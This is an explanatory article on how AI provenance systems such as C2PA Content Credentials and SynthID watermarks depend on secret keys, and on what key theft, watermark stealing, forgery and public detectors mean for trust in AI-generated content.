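# Custody, leakage and revocation of the secret keys behind AI provenance systems

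## What the secret keys in AI provenance systems do

A provenance system records or reveals where a piece of content came from. AI companies, camera makers and publishers use these systems so that a reader, an editor or a court can find out whether a machine made a picture or a paragraph, and whose machine it was. Some systems hide a watermark, a statistical pattern that a generator places in text, images, audio or video while producing them. Others attach a record of the content's origin and sign it digitally, so that any later change shows. Both methods depend on secret keys, which are long, unguessable numbers. Anyone who copies a key, or gains control of the machine that uses it, can produce watermarks or signatures that look exactly like the owner's.

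### Shared secrets and key pairs

A watermark key is the secret that determines a watermark's pattern. A text generator, for example, can use the key to favor some words over others that would work about equally well. The detector, the program or service that tests content for a watermark, uses the same key to check whether the text favors the expected words. To anyone without the key, the word choices should look like chance.

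In *SoK*, a survey of more than 100 papers on watermarking, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) allow for four separate keys: one to generate the mark, one to detect it, one to decode any message inside it, and one to attribute content to a particular model. They add that in many schemes some or all of these keys are identical. Most deployed schemes are symmetric, meaning that the same secret key is used to embed and detect the mark. A provider using such a scheme cannot give outsiders the key to check marks without also enabling them to make marks.

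Digital signatures avoid this with a pair of linked keys. The private half, the signing key, produces signatures, and the public half checks them. The owner can publish the public half because it can't be used to make signatures. This relies on nobody being able to compute the private half from the public half, which a large quantum computer could do for the signature algorithms in common use today. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the main open standard for signed provenance records in media files. It plans to add ML-DSA, a family of algorithms that should withstand such a computer, once the common cryptographic libraries have stable support for it.

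### One signed image, step by step

When an AI image generator attaches a Content Credential (the public name for a C2PA record) to a picture, it first writes statements about the picture, called "assertions". Two are compulsory (C2PA, 2025). One lists the actions the software performed, such as "created" or "edited", and includes a field that identifies an AI system's work. The other ties the record to the file, typically through a cryptographic hash, a short digest that changes if even one pixel does. The generator then signs the whole bundle with its signing key.

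The signature alone proves only that the holder of some private key signed. The generator therefore includes a certificate, which binds the matching public key to a named organisation, product or device. A certificate authority (CA) issues the certificate and signs it with its own private key. C2PA requires a product to pass a conformance and security evaluation before it can obtain a certificate, which then records the product's security level.

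C2PA keeps a trust list of the certificate authorities (CAs) whose certificates a validator accepts. A validator is software that checks a content signature, its certificate and its timestamp. The result a viewer sees can depend on which list the validator uses. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, an earlier interim list has been frozen since 1 January 2026, but validators may still use it, and the public Verify tool continued to use it after the freeze.

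The generator can also send a hash of the record to a timestamp authority, an independent service that signs a statement that certain data existed at a certain time. Without a timestamp, the record on the flooded street becomes invalid when its certificate expires. With one, a validator can confirm years later that the record was signed while the certificate was valid. Timestamps also help after a revocation, a public declaration that nobody should trust a certificate or key from a stated date onward. Signatures timestamped before that date can remain valid. Timestamp authorities have a separate trust list.

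When a journalist opens the downloaded picture in a validator, the software recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, traces the certificate to a certificate authority on the trust list, and checks that the timestamp falls within the certificate's validity period. If every check passes, the journalist sees the signer's name.

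The journalist learns fairly little from this check. C2PA stresses that it covers whether the record is well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a known trust list, not whether its statements are true. The signer is not responsible for statements that the software merely gathered from elsewhere. Whoever controls the signing key can therefore attach any statement to any picture, and every step above will still succeed.

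The journalist may also find no record, because social media platforms often strip it when they resize an image. C2PA's remedy is to hide a watermark in the image containing an identifier that software can use to find a stored copy of the record. A single image can therefore depend on both a signing key and a watermark key.

### What each key allows

Forgery here means putting a valid mark or signature on content that its supposed source did not produce. The powers in the table follow from the mechanics above. The row for a detection-only key applies to schemes that split the watermark secret.

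| Key | Mark or sign | Detect or check | Remove the mark | Forge | Issue certificates | Who suffers if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark key (one secret for everything) | Yes | Yes | Can help | Yes, in the provider's name | No | The provider, who takes the blame for forgeries; people whose genuine work tests as AI-made; everyone who relies on the detector |
| Detection-only watermark key | No | Yes | Can help | Depends on the scheme | No | The provider; readers who meet AI content without its mark |
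| Content-signing key | Yes, under the name on its certificate | Needs only the public key | Needs no key | Yes, under that name | No | The named signer and the audience that trusts the name |
| CA's key | Yes, after certifying a key of the holder's own | Needs only the public key | Needs no key | Yes, under any name that validators accept from that CA | Yes | Every honest customer of the CA, and everyone whose validator accepts it |
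| Timestamp authority's key | Timestamps only | Needs only the public key | Needs no key | False dates only; backdates signatures from another stolen key | No | Anyone who relies on dates, above all after a revocation |

The column on removal shows that the two techniques fail differently. Anyone can delete a signed record, so stealing the signing key doesn't make removal easier. Watermarks resist deletion, but secrecy matters for them because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, an attacker can sometimes use the keys, or just access to a detector, to build a stronger removal attack.

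Keeping the key secret is not always worth the trouble, though. Zhao and colleagues see no harm in publishing it if the watermark only has to preserve quality and keep error rates low. A company that wants to keep AI-generated images out of its training data is in roughly this position, because few people gain anything by fooling it, but the key needs protection once someone has a reason to cheat.

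### Two kinds of false result

Someone with a compromised key can pass off a fake as genuine or genuine material as AI-made, depending largely on what the key is used to prove.

Someone with a camera maker's signing key can pass off a generated image as a photograph. They sign the image with a statement that a camera captured it, and the validator displays a trusted name. A watermark key is less useful for this. Its holder can alter an AI image until the detector finds no watermark, but that result is not strong evidence that a person made the image.

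The watermark key is much more dangerous when used to make real footage look AI-generated. One of C2PA's example uses involves a human rights defender who films police violence and sends the footage to an organisation that checks, among other things, that it contains no AI-generated content. Someone with an AI company's video watermark key could embed the company's watermark in a copy of such footage and invite people to test it. The detector would report a match, and the police could then dismiss the footage as fake. An AI company's signing key would also work, since the forger could attach a signed statement that a model had created the scene.

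Low published error rates give no protection here, and the definition shows why. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, a detector has a false positive rate of at most ε if, for any fixed content x,

Pr[Detect_k(x) = true] ≤ ε,

where the probability is taken over the random choice of the key k. The content has to be independent of the key. A forger who holds k composes x with k in view, so the bound does not apply, and an ε of one in a billion is no comfort to the person in the footage.

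An attacker can forge some watermarked content without the key. Because a robust watermark survives small edits, the attacker can ask a model for a harmless paragraph, change a few words to make it vile, and keep the mark. Strict unforgeability would mean that nobody without the key can produce marked content that the model did not output word for word. Zhao and colleagues observe that a single test cannot provide both this and robustness. They avoid the conflict by running two tests on the same watermark, a tolerant one for detecting AI content and an exact one for attributing content to a model's owner. The exact test can use digital signatures, so its checking key can be public. A provider that offers only the tolerant test remains open to forgery by editing, however well it guards its secret key.

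### Who runs these systems now

Marking AI output is no longer voluntary in the EU. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-made. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that reached the market on or after that date. Older systems had a grace period that ended on 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

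The Act does not say how to mark AI-generated content, so Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) set out methods in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Because no single technique yet meets the Act's requirements, they ask for both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark on most media. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so they ask for only a watermark on passages longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The Code does not name a standard for the signed metadata, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, concludes that only C2PA's technology fits the description.

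The Code requires signatories to protect the confidentiality of their private signing keys, except where the setting does not permit it, such as when the system runs on a user's own machine. It has no equivalent requirement for watermark keys, and only requires signatories to secure access to a detector where open access could compromise the marking technique. Watermark keys seem to need the stricter rule, because the holder of a typical one can use it to mark, detect and forge. The Code does require signatories to test whether someone can alter a mark to misrepresent where content came from.

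Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that does not sign must still meet the Article 50 duties and, as the European Commission explains, must show different national authorities that its own measures are adequate. By 18 November 2026 the provider section had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

Anthropic uses both kinds of mark. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for nineteen models, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, and Content Credentials for files such as PNG and JPEG images. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings for how the model picks words. Anthropic applies the marks worldwide, and the watermark is also present when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The watermarking secret, or something that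 can use it, presumably has to work inside those clouds too, which increases the number of people and machines to guard.

The difference between shared secrets and key pairs affects who may check a file. Anyone can test a file for Anthropic's Content Credentials at no charge, but Anthropic offers watermark detection only in a private preview, to regulators, journalists, researchers and other eligible organisations. It also warns that a mark may mean only that Claude proofread or translated a person's work, and that heavy editing can erase the mark from text that Claude wrote.

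### Four pressures on a key holder

A key can fail through extraction, when someone copies the secret, or through misuse, when someone makes the device or service that holds it sign something false. The standard defence, a hardware security module (HSM), protects only against extraction. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that uses a key on request without releasing it, so an intruder who can send it requests can misuse the key without copying it.

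Most security engineering focuses on theft by outsiders. Insiders are harder to stop because an engineer who runs the signing service already has the access an outsider would need to gain. One defense is threshold custody, which divides control of a key so that at least t of n holders must act together to use it. With t = 3 and n = 5, a bribed employee who is one of the holders needs two accomplices.

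A government may order a company to surrender a key, run a detector on a dissident's leaflet, or sign something false. Such an order can bind honest staff as well as corrupt ones, and splitting the key among five holders gives little protection if the same government can compel all five.

A custodian can also make mistakes without an adversary, such as when a CA certifies the wrong party or a programmer leaves a key in published code. Outsiders can catch some of these errors if the custodian keeps a transparency log, a public append-only record of every certificate or signature it issues. A log doesn't help with a leaked watermark key, because whoever holds the key can forge marks in secret. The provider can replace the key, which starts a new key epoch (the period during which one version of a key is in use), but text and images from the old epoch will still be in circulation, and the leaked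 key will still match them.

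## What a watermark key reveals and permits

SynthID-Text is a good scheme for working out what a thief gains from a watermark key, because Google DeepMind has published the method and at least two major chatbots use it. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) described it after Google had put it into its Gemini chatbot. Claude's text watermark is a version of the same method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Both companies keep their keys secret, but anyone can read the method and download Google's code.

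### How SynthID-Text marks a text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and…", "overcast" and "grey" are both likely next words and "sugary" is very unlikely. Normally an arbitrary random number determines whether the software picks "overcast" or "grey", but with SynthID-Text the key influences the choice.

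The software first feeds the key k and the four most recent tokens into a hash function, which turns them into a random-looking number called the seed:

r_t = h(x_{t−4}, x_{t−3}, x_{t−2}, x_{t−1}, k)

The same four tokens and the same key always give the same seed, but nobody can predict the seed without the key. From the seed, the software calculates a row of scores, each 0 or 1, for every candidate token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 scores per token. The scores for "grey" might start 1, 0, 0 and those for "overcast" 0, 1, 0. Both would get new scores after a different four tokens.

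A knockout tournament then picks the word. The software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word appears many times and "sugary" probably not at all. It then pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first score advances, and a coin flip settles ties. The winners form new pairs and compete on their second scores, and so on until one token is left. Three rounds need eight candidates, but thirty would need more than a billion, so the software can instead calculate how each round shifts the probabilities.

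If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, half of the first-round pairs contain both words. The winner's first score in these pairs is the higher of two coin flips, so it is 1 three times out of four. In the remaining pairs both words are the same, and the score is 1 half the time. The winners' first scores therefore average 0.625 instead of 0.5. Later rounds add less, because each one reduces the remaining uncertainty about the next word. When only one word is plausible, as with "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", all the candidates are the same and the tournament changes nothing. This is why the watermark is weaker in factual passages and code.

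Readers should not notice the watermark because, averaged over all possible seeds, every word keeps the probability that the model gave it. Google tested the effect on quality by sending some Gemini users watermarked answers and others unwatermarked ones. Over about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.02% or less, which was not statistically significant.

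### How the detector decides

The detector needs the text, the key and the hashing method, but it doesn't need the language model. At each position it recomputes the seed from the four preceding tokens, works out the scores of the token that actually appears there, and averages everything:

Score(x) = (1 / mT) × Σ_t Σ_ℓ g_ℓ(x_t, r_t)

Here T is the number of tokens, m is the number of rounds, and g_ℓ(x_t, r_t) is the score of token x_t in round ℓ.

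At one token per word and 30 rounds per token, a 200-word text gives the detector 6,000 values to average. If a person wrote the text, the key had no influence on the words, so each value is effectively a coin flip with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Assuming the values are independent, the standard error of their average is 0.5/√6,000, or about 0.0065. An average of 0.52 is then about 3.1 standard errors above 0.5, and an unmarked text would score that high about once in a thousand times. Over 800 words, the same average would be 6.2 standard errors above 0.5, and an unmarked text would score that high less than once in a billion times.

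The independence assumption is a simplification. If a writer repeats a five-word phrase, its last word gets the same 30 values each time, and counting them again overstates the evidence. Even at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, a university that tested 50,000 honest essays would accuse about fifty students.

A provider can use a better detector than the plain average. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used a scoring function they had trained on marked and unmarked texts. Omidi, Dong and Wang prove in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* that the plain average is vulnerable to an increase in the number of tournament rounds, and they built an attack that exploits this without access to the system's internals.

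### What a thief can do with the key

The key is the only part of the formula that an outsider can't look up or reasonably guess. Anyone who has it can calculate g_ℓ(x_t, r_t) for any word in any context, which is enough to detect, remove and forge the mark.

The simplest use of a stolen key is detection. The thief can run the formula on a laptop as often as they like without the provider knowing. Anthropic decides who may use its detector, but someone with the key can bypass that restriction. The thief could test an anonymous pamphlet or a rival's report. A positive result would show only that Claude probably had a part in writing the text, since neither the watermark nor the key contains anything about the user. That may still harm a student or novelist who has denied using AI.

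The thief can also see which words raise a text's score, then reword those passages and check the result until the average is back near 0.5. Someone without the key can't tell which words to change or when to stop, so they probably have to rewrite more heavily.

A thief can forge the watermark by running the same tournament on their own model, such as a downloadable one without safety training. Everything that model writes then carries the provider's mark. Zhao and colleagues count it as a benefit of watermarking that it can help prove whether harmful content attributed to a model came from it. Once the key leaks, the provider can no longer use the watermark to clear itself of a forged text, and it can disown a harmful text that its model did write by pointing to the leak.

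The theft leaves no trace in the content. The detector's result depends only on the text and the key, so if Claude and a forger's model produced the same paragraph, both copies would get the same score, however sensitive the detector. The provider would have to learn of the theft some other way, perhaps from the access logs of the machine that held the key. It could also keep a copy of everything its model writes and check suspicious texts against that archive. Dathathri and colleagues discuss such archives as an alternative to watermarking, but object that storing every conversation raises privacy concerns.

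Some newer schemes would avoid part of this problem by letting outsiders check a watermark without the key used to make it. A provider that uses the same key to make and check watermarks can only replace a leaked key, and text marked with the old one stays exposed.

### Learning the mark without the key

A forger may not have to steal the key. Each watermarked response reveals a little about what the key favors, and a customer can collect as many responses as they pay for.

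Researchers worked this out on an earlier family of watermarks, often called red-green schemes, where the key divides the vocabulary into favored "green" words and disfavored "red" ones. The division usually changes after each word or group of words. Someone who compares enough marked text with ordinary text can see which words appear too often. The simplest version, Unigram, uses one green list throughout, so the pattern is particularly easy to detect.

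Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) automated the process in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*. For less than $50, they could both imitate and remove watermarks that researchers had considered safe, with an average success rate above 80%. They did this without recovering the key, using only an approximation of its effects. Earlier work had suggested that an attacker might learn to imitate a watermark this way, but Jovanović and colleagues were the first to notice how much the same knowledge helps with removal.

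Dathathri and colleagues cite that result and accept that generative watermarks, including SynthID-Text, are vulnerable to the attack. The four-token context should slow an attacker down, because most four-token sequences are too rare for the attacker to learn what the key favors after them. It is unlikely to stop someone with a large budget, since common phrases recur. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) later reported tests of an adaptive form of stealing, using 10,000 marked texts and two small open models.

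A forger can edit a genuine marked passage without knowing the watermark pattern. Kodama, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *SIMKEY*, try to prevent this by deriving the seed from the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact words. An unrelated insertion should then change the seed and weaken the mark. In their tests, however, replacing words with unrelated ones weakened the mark about as much with SimKey as with ordinary hashing, although SimKey's mark better survived translation into French and back. A forger who only adds a "not" would probably change the measured meaning too little to change the seed.

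### Several keys instead of one

A forger who learns a watermark from many responses relies on all of them carrying the same pattern. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025; revised for ICML 2026) describes a defense that varies the pattern. The provider holds several keys and picks one at random for each response. The detector tests a text against all the keys and accepts it as genuine only if exactly one matches. Because the forger can't tell which key was used for which response, the forger learns a blend of the patterns and tends to produce text that matches two or more keys.

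Let r be the number of keys and p the probability that a forged text matches any given one. If the matches are independent, the chance that exactly one key matches is

r p (1 − p)^(r−1) ≤ (1 − 1/r)^(r−1)

The right-hand side is the forger's highest possible success rate, reached when p = 1/r. With four keys it is 0.75³, or about 42%, however many responses the forger has collected. This limit matters because forgers of a single-key watermark succeed more often as they collect more marked texts. In one experiment by Aremu and colleagues, the success rate was at most 9% with 100 marked texts or fewer, and 79% with 10,000.

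A 42% bound is a weak guarantee. Adding keys hardly improves it, because the bound never falls below 1/e, about 37%. The chance of forging a sound digital signature without its key is practically zero, and Aremu and colleagues say they don't offer a comparable guarantee.

The bound also depends on conditions that a provider can't easily verify. The forger must be unable to sort responses by key. The matches must be independent and equally likely for every key, and Aremu and colleagues stress that hiding the key labels does not make this true. They also assume that the forger cannot use the detector, because a forger who could would be able to keep making texts until one matched exactly one key.

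The measured results are better than the bound, as long as the forger can't separate the keys. The multi-key figures in the first two rows and the last row are for four keys. Success means that the forger produces a harmful text that the detector accepts as genuine.

| What the forger does | Success against one key | Success against several keys |
|---|---|---|
| Learns word patterns from marked texts | 64–87% | 15–26% |
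| Trains a model to imitate marked texts | 74–82% | 1–6% |
| Sorts the texts by key without any labels | Does not apply | Up to 62% |
| Learns to sort from texts with key labels | Does not apply | Up to 65% |

The last two rows are the main reason for caution. An outside forger should not have labelled texts, but sorting without labels worked almost as well against Unigram. It worked less well against SelfHash, a red-green scheme that uses several tokens of context. With the largest collection, 5,000 texts per key, sorting without labels reached 45% when the forger knew the watermark's settings and 1% or less when they did not. Providers therefore gain something by keeping their settings secret as well as their keys, but it would be unwise to depend on that. The main text experiments all used red-green watermarks and fairly small models, so it isn't clear how well the results carry over to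 SynthID-Text in a large chatbot.

Using several keys does little harm to ordinary detection. With four keys, the detector missed at most 3% of genuine texts. Several keys also let the provider see signs of forgery that a single key would miss. A failed forgery against one key looks like any unmarked text, but a text that matches two keys was probably forged or assembled from more than one response, and a series of such texts may reveal a forgery campaign. Because a user may only have pasted together two answers from the same chatbot, Aremu and colleagues recommend sending these texts for review instead of calling them forgeries.

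Using four keys instead of one made no difference to how often paraphrasing removed the SelfHash watermark. An ordinary paraphrasing program removed it from 1 to 3% of texts, and a stronger version from Jovanović and colleagues removed it from about 90%.

Random key selection doesn't help against theft either. Someone who steals one of the four keys can mark text with that key alone, and the detector will accept it as genuine. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that a provider may still have to replace stolen keys. Random selection defends against imitation, but it gives the custodian more secrets to guard.

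### The dispute over Google's image watermark

SynthID also marks images, using a different method that alters pixels. In April 2026, a software developer using the name Aloshdenny published code and a write-up, claiming to have reverse-engineered this method. Weatherbed (2026) reported in The Verge article *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that the developer claimed to show how to strip the mark from generated images and insert it into other pictures. The developer had looked for a pattern that many generated images share, and nobody alleged that a key had leaked.

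Google told The Verge that the claim was untrue and that the tool could not reliably remove SynthID watermarks. The two sides disagreed less about removal than the headlines suggested. According to AIChief, the developer conceded that they had been unable to remove the mark completely and called SynthID "genuinely good engineering". According to AI Directory, the developer claimed to have weakened the mark enough to confuse detectors on some images. Weatherbed's verdict was "Kind of, but not really."

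Attackers could already remove image watermarks without the key. UnMarker, a tool built at the University of Waterloo, distorts unusual pixel frequencies without any knowledge of the watermark in use. It worked more than half the time on images from different AI models, including ones with SynthID marks, according to the university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*. For images, then, keeping the key secret does little to stop a determined attacker from removing the watermark, and mainly helps prevent forgery.

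The insertion claim is therefore the more serious one, and the developer and Google flatly disagree about it. Settling the dispute convincingly would require tests with Google's own detector on a wide range of real photographs. A copied pattern that works on some plain images might fail on other images, but even partial success would matter if a forger could choose which photograph to discredit.

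People have begun to rely on the mark in exactly the cases where someone would gain from forging it. In July 2026 SynthID helped expose a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell, who had been in hospital the month before and faced rumors about his health. The mark had survived screenshots and reposting, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. A forged mark could have discredited a real picture just as persuasively. OpenAI had joined the SynthID program that May, so its images now carry the mark too.

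*Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Google opened the detector for images and video to everyone on 7 October 2026. Journalists can now check pictures themselves, but forgers can also test whether the detector recognises a mark they have inserted before they publish the picture. The guarantee that Aremu and colleagues derived would not cover a public detector like this one, even if Google used several keys.

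## Letting others check a watermark without giving them the key

Anyone can now test a picture for Google's watermark, because Google keeps the key and returns only the result. Public testing is harder to offer for text. A newspaper that wants to test a leaked memo for Claude's watermark has to ask Anthropic. If Anthropic gave the newspaper the key instead, the newspaper's staff could forge the watermark, and so could anyone who broke into its computers.

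A provider can run the watermark test itself, hand out keys that work on only some content, or use a mark that anybody can check with public information. Only provider-run detection is widely used, and the alternatives are mostly research prototypes.

### Asking the provider

To use a detection service, the newspaper has to trust the provider with the memo and trust the answer it gets back. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) object to both requirements in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. A patient who wonders whether an AI wrote their medical summary may not want to send it to an AI company. If someone takes a company to court over a text that its model allegedly wrote, the company is not a neutral judge of whether the text carries its watermark.

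A detection service can also help attackers, who can submit a text, change it and submit it again. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to measure this effect, which researchers had assumed made public detectors too dangerous. It simulated attackers with different amounts of information. The table shows the results for Gumbel-max, a watermark that, like SynthID-Text, uses the key to determine the random choice of each word.

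| What the detector returns | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by changing 10% of the text | Forgery by rephrasing | Forgery by changing 10% of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no access) | 70% | 1.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Yes or no | 81% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| A score for every token | 99.9% | 72% | 21% | 56% |

A yes-or-no answer from the detector reveals little. Someone removing the watermark can use it to know when to stop, so they succeed somewhat more often and damage the text less, but it hardly helps a forger. Detailed scores help forgers a great deal, and on a red-green watermark they raised the success rate of forgery by rephrasing from under 1% to 79%. A single score for the whole text is about as dangerous as a score for every token, because the attacker can see how it changes as they change the wording.

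The provider should therefore return only a yes-or-no verdict. It should also limit the number of queries, even though forgers did badly with such verdicts in these tests. The detector had a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, so someone who submits several thousand wordings of the same libel should expect a few to pass as watermarked by chance.

Keeping the detector private does much less to prevent removal. Rephrasing removed the mark from 70% of texts without any access at all.

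### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the provider uses two keys and picks one of them at random for each token. It releases a detector that uses one key and keeps the other private. An honest text should contain about as much evidence of one key as of the other, so the provider can look for tampering by comparing the two scores:

T = S_public − S_private

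T should be close to zero in an untouched text. A forger using the public detector raises S_public but leaves S_private unchanged, so T becomes large and positive. Someone removing the mark pushes T in the negative direction. Small changes don't fool the provider's combined test, and large ones reveal the tampering by creating an imbalance between the two scores.

A careful attacker can sometimes fool the public detector and still pass the provider's private tests. When attackers could see the public score for every token and planned for the imbalance test, their best forgeries fooled the public detector 99.9% of the time and passed both private tests 45% of the time. Rephrasing removed the watermark up to 99% of the time, compared with 81% for attackers with no detector. Careful attackers who saw only yes-or-no answers did about as well as those with no access.

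Milis and colleagues conclude that detection could be public, since the added risk to the provider is limited. That conclusion is fair for the provider, but less so for a reader. Someone who runs the public detector on a forged text will see a match. Only the provider can tell them that the private half does not match, so they still have to take its word for it.

### What the rules ask of detectors

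The EU's Code of Practice lets signatories offer detection as a published specification, software or an online service. For a watermark with a single shared secret key, an online service is the only sensible choice, because a determined user could probably extract the key from software on their own computer. Detection must be free, although companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the service is expensive to run.

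The general public must have access to the detector for any content it may see. Bontcheva and colleagues make an exception for text, where providers may restrict watermark detection to verified experts with a legitimate need. They justify this by the risk of misleading results, not the need to protect the key, and the exception is supposed to end once better text detectors become standard.

Anthropic uses this exception. Organisations apply for its private preview through a request form, and eligible applicants include law enforcement, fact-checkers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Anthropic also admits selected businesses that have to check their own Claude output for marks, and it plans to widen access over time.

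Some of the Code's requirements make query attacks harder to stop. It encourages rate limits, but it also requires free access, with no restriction on the volume of requests, for regulators, police, the media, researchers and several other groups. An attacker who hijacks a newsroom's account could therefore send unlimited queries. Providers must also delete submitted content immediately after testing it, and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security. The deletion rule protects a newspaper's source, but it probably makes it harder to notice that one user has submitted the same paragraph 400 times with small changes.

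Users can ask for a digitally signed copy of a result that includes the time, the detector's identity and a hash of the content. A fact-checker could publish it so that others don't have to repeat the test. The provider then has one more signing key to protect, because anyone who stole it could sign false results.

A provider that goes out of business without replacing its detector must make it available to the authorities that enforce the AI Act, so that they can still test old content. If the watermark uses one shared secret, those authorities may also be able to forge it.

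Fact-checkers also have to know which company to ask. At present they upload an image to each provider's system in turn, as IPTC describes. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, and the Code allows several ways of doing so:

- a common interface that sends each query to the right detectors
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use
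- a shared detector run by a group of providers
- another solution that works comparably well

Each company can keep its own key if the companies share only a common interface or a directory that points users to the right detector. A shared detector might hold many companies' keys in one place, which would make it a much more attractive target for attackers, unless it only forwards queries to each company's own detector.

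California's AI Transparency Act, enacted in September 2024, also requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free public detection tool. The requirement covers images, video and audio but not text, and it lets providers restrict access to the tool in response to demonstrable security risks. The legislature later moved the Act's start date from January to August 2026.

### Keys that work on one subject

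A provider may want to let others test for its watermark, but only in some content. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) proposes keys that work only on permitted subjects. It gives the example of a scientific conference that wants its area chairs to check submissions for AI-written text. With an ordinary key, a chair could also test papers in other fields, or scan a colleague's public posts to find out what that colleague uses AI for.

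The model first drafts an answer, and a classifier labels its subject, say medicine. The software combines the label with a master key to get a secret number for medicine, then uses that number to derive the key to a pseudorandom code. The code produces strings of bits that look random to anyone without the code's key, but someone with that key can recognise such a string even after some of the bits have changed. The model then writes the answer again, using one of these strings in place of its usual random choices.

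To test a text, the detector labels its subject and recalculates the secret number for that subject. It then works out from the words which random choices the model made and checks whether those choices form a valid string. A chair's key can calculate the secret numbers only for permitted subjects. The provider could instead create a separate key for every combination of labels, but 50 yes-or-no labels would require 2⁵⁰ keys, about a quadrillion.

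Huang and colleagues prove that, for subjects outside the policy, a key holder can't detect the mark, forge it or use the key to remove it with small edits. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions and a reliable classifier. They also assume the attacker has only one policy key, so they don't cover two key holders who pool their keys.

The construction is still symmetric for permitted subjects. A chair with the medicine key can calculate the same secret that the provider uses to mark medical texts, so the chair could forge those marks too. Separate keys for each subject limit the damage from a leak to one subject, but they don't give the chair a key that can only detect marks.

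The prototype is far from practical use. Huang and colleagues tested it with a small language model on five subjects. The keys detected between 86% and 98% of texts on their own subject, but also flagged between 14% and 33% of texts on other subjects. The sports key flagged 26% of the medical texts. The main cause is a high false-positive rate in the pseudorandom code they used. The keys would presumably flag a good deal of human writing as well, so a conference could not rely on them to accuse an author.

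Detection also involves running the text through the language model again, which took 4.6 seconds for 400 tokens. Unlike a user of SynthID-Text's detector, a chair would need a copy of the model as well as a key, and most large AI companies would not hand over the model. Inserting or deleting words also badly disrupts detection.

### A signature inside the text

Fairoze and colleagues designed a watermark that anyone can detect without a secret key. The provider embeds it with a private signing key, and detection uses only the matching public key.

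The model writes an opening passage as usual. The software hashes the passage, signs the hash, and adds extra bits that allow for some errors. It then hides the resulting string in the text that follows. For each bit, the model writes a short block of tokens, and a public hash function turns the block into a 0 or a 1. If the result is the wrong bit, the software throws the block away and the model tries again. Each block should take about two attempts on average. A checker reads the bits back from the blocks, reconstructs the signature and tests it against the opening passage.

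The newspaper could do all this on its own computer, without showing anyone the memo. A thief who copied everything on that computer would learn nothing that helps with forgery. To get a match on a new text, a forger would have to steal the signing key or copy a long enough stretch of genuine output. Copying is a risk if a detection tool gives one result for a whole document, because someone could put a genuine passage in the middle of an invented article. The tool would need to show which passage the signature covers.

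The mark needs a lot of text. A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long. If each bit needed a block of ten tokens, the signature would fill 5,120 tokens, not counting the opening passage and the error correction. That is far above the EU Code's threshold of 200 tokens.

The mark is also fragile, since it survives only if a long enough run of tokens remains exactly as the model wrote it. Changing one word in the opening passage changes its hash, so the signature no longer matches. A long document may contain other signed passages, but a student who lightly edits an essay throughout could break all the signatures without trying.

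### PP-Mark's receipts for images

Ko and Kim (2026), in *PP-Mark*, combine a watermark that survives editing with a proof that doesn't. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from a grid of random numbers and gradually turn it into a picture. PP-Mark hides its pattern in that starting grid. The pattern depends on a public value b, which the software calculates from the producer's secret binding key k:

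b = H(c, k)

H is a hash function, and c is a hash of the prompt, the model's name, the random seed and the image size. The value b determines whether PP-Mark nudges each number in the grid up or down. To check an image, anyone can run the generation process backwards to estimate the starting grid, then compare 1,000 positions with the pattern for b.

Because b is public, a forger can work out the pattern and adjust another image until it scores well. So the producer also issues a receipt containing a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The receipt proves that the producer knew a key k that gives b, and that the recorded starting values at 32 of the 1,000 positions follow from b. A hash of the finished image helps select the 32 positions, and the checker compares that hash with the image, so nobody can move the receipt to a different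 image.

Ko and Kim attacked PP-Mark and six other image watermarks, giving the attacker full access to each detector but allowing only tiny changes to each pixel. The other six detectors accepted every forgery. Using its score alone, PP-Mark accepted 76% of forgeries with one version of Stable Diffusion and 11% with a larger one. It accepted none when the check also required a valid receipt.

The receipt fails if even one pixel changes, which rules it out for most pictures on social media. The score tolerates edits much better. With the smaller model, it still identified 94% of marked images after heavy JPEG compression and 87% after cropping to three quarters of their area. A checker who has only an edited copy must rely on the score, which is the part an attacker can fool.

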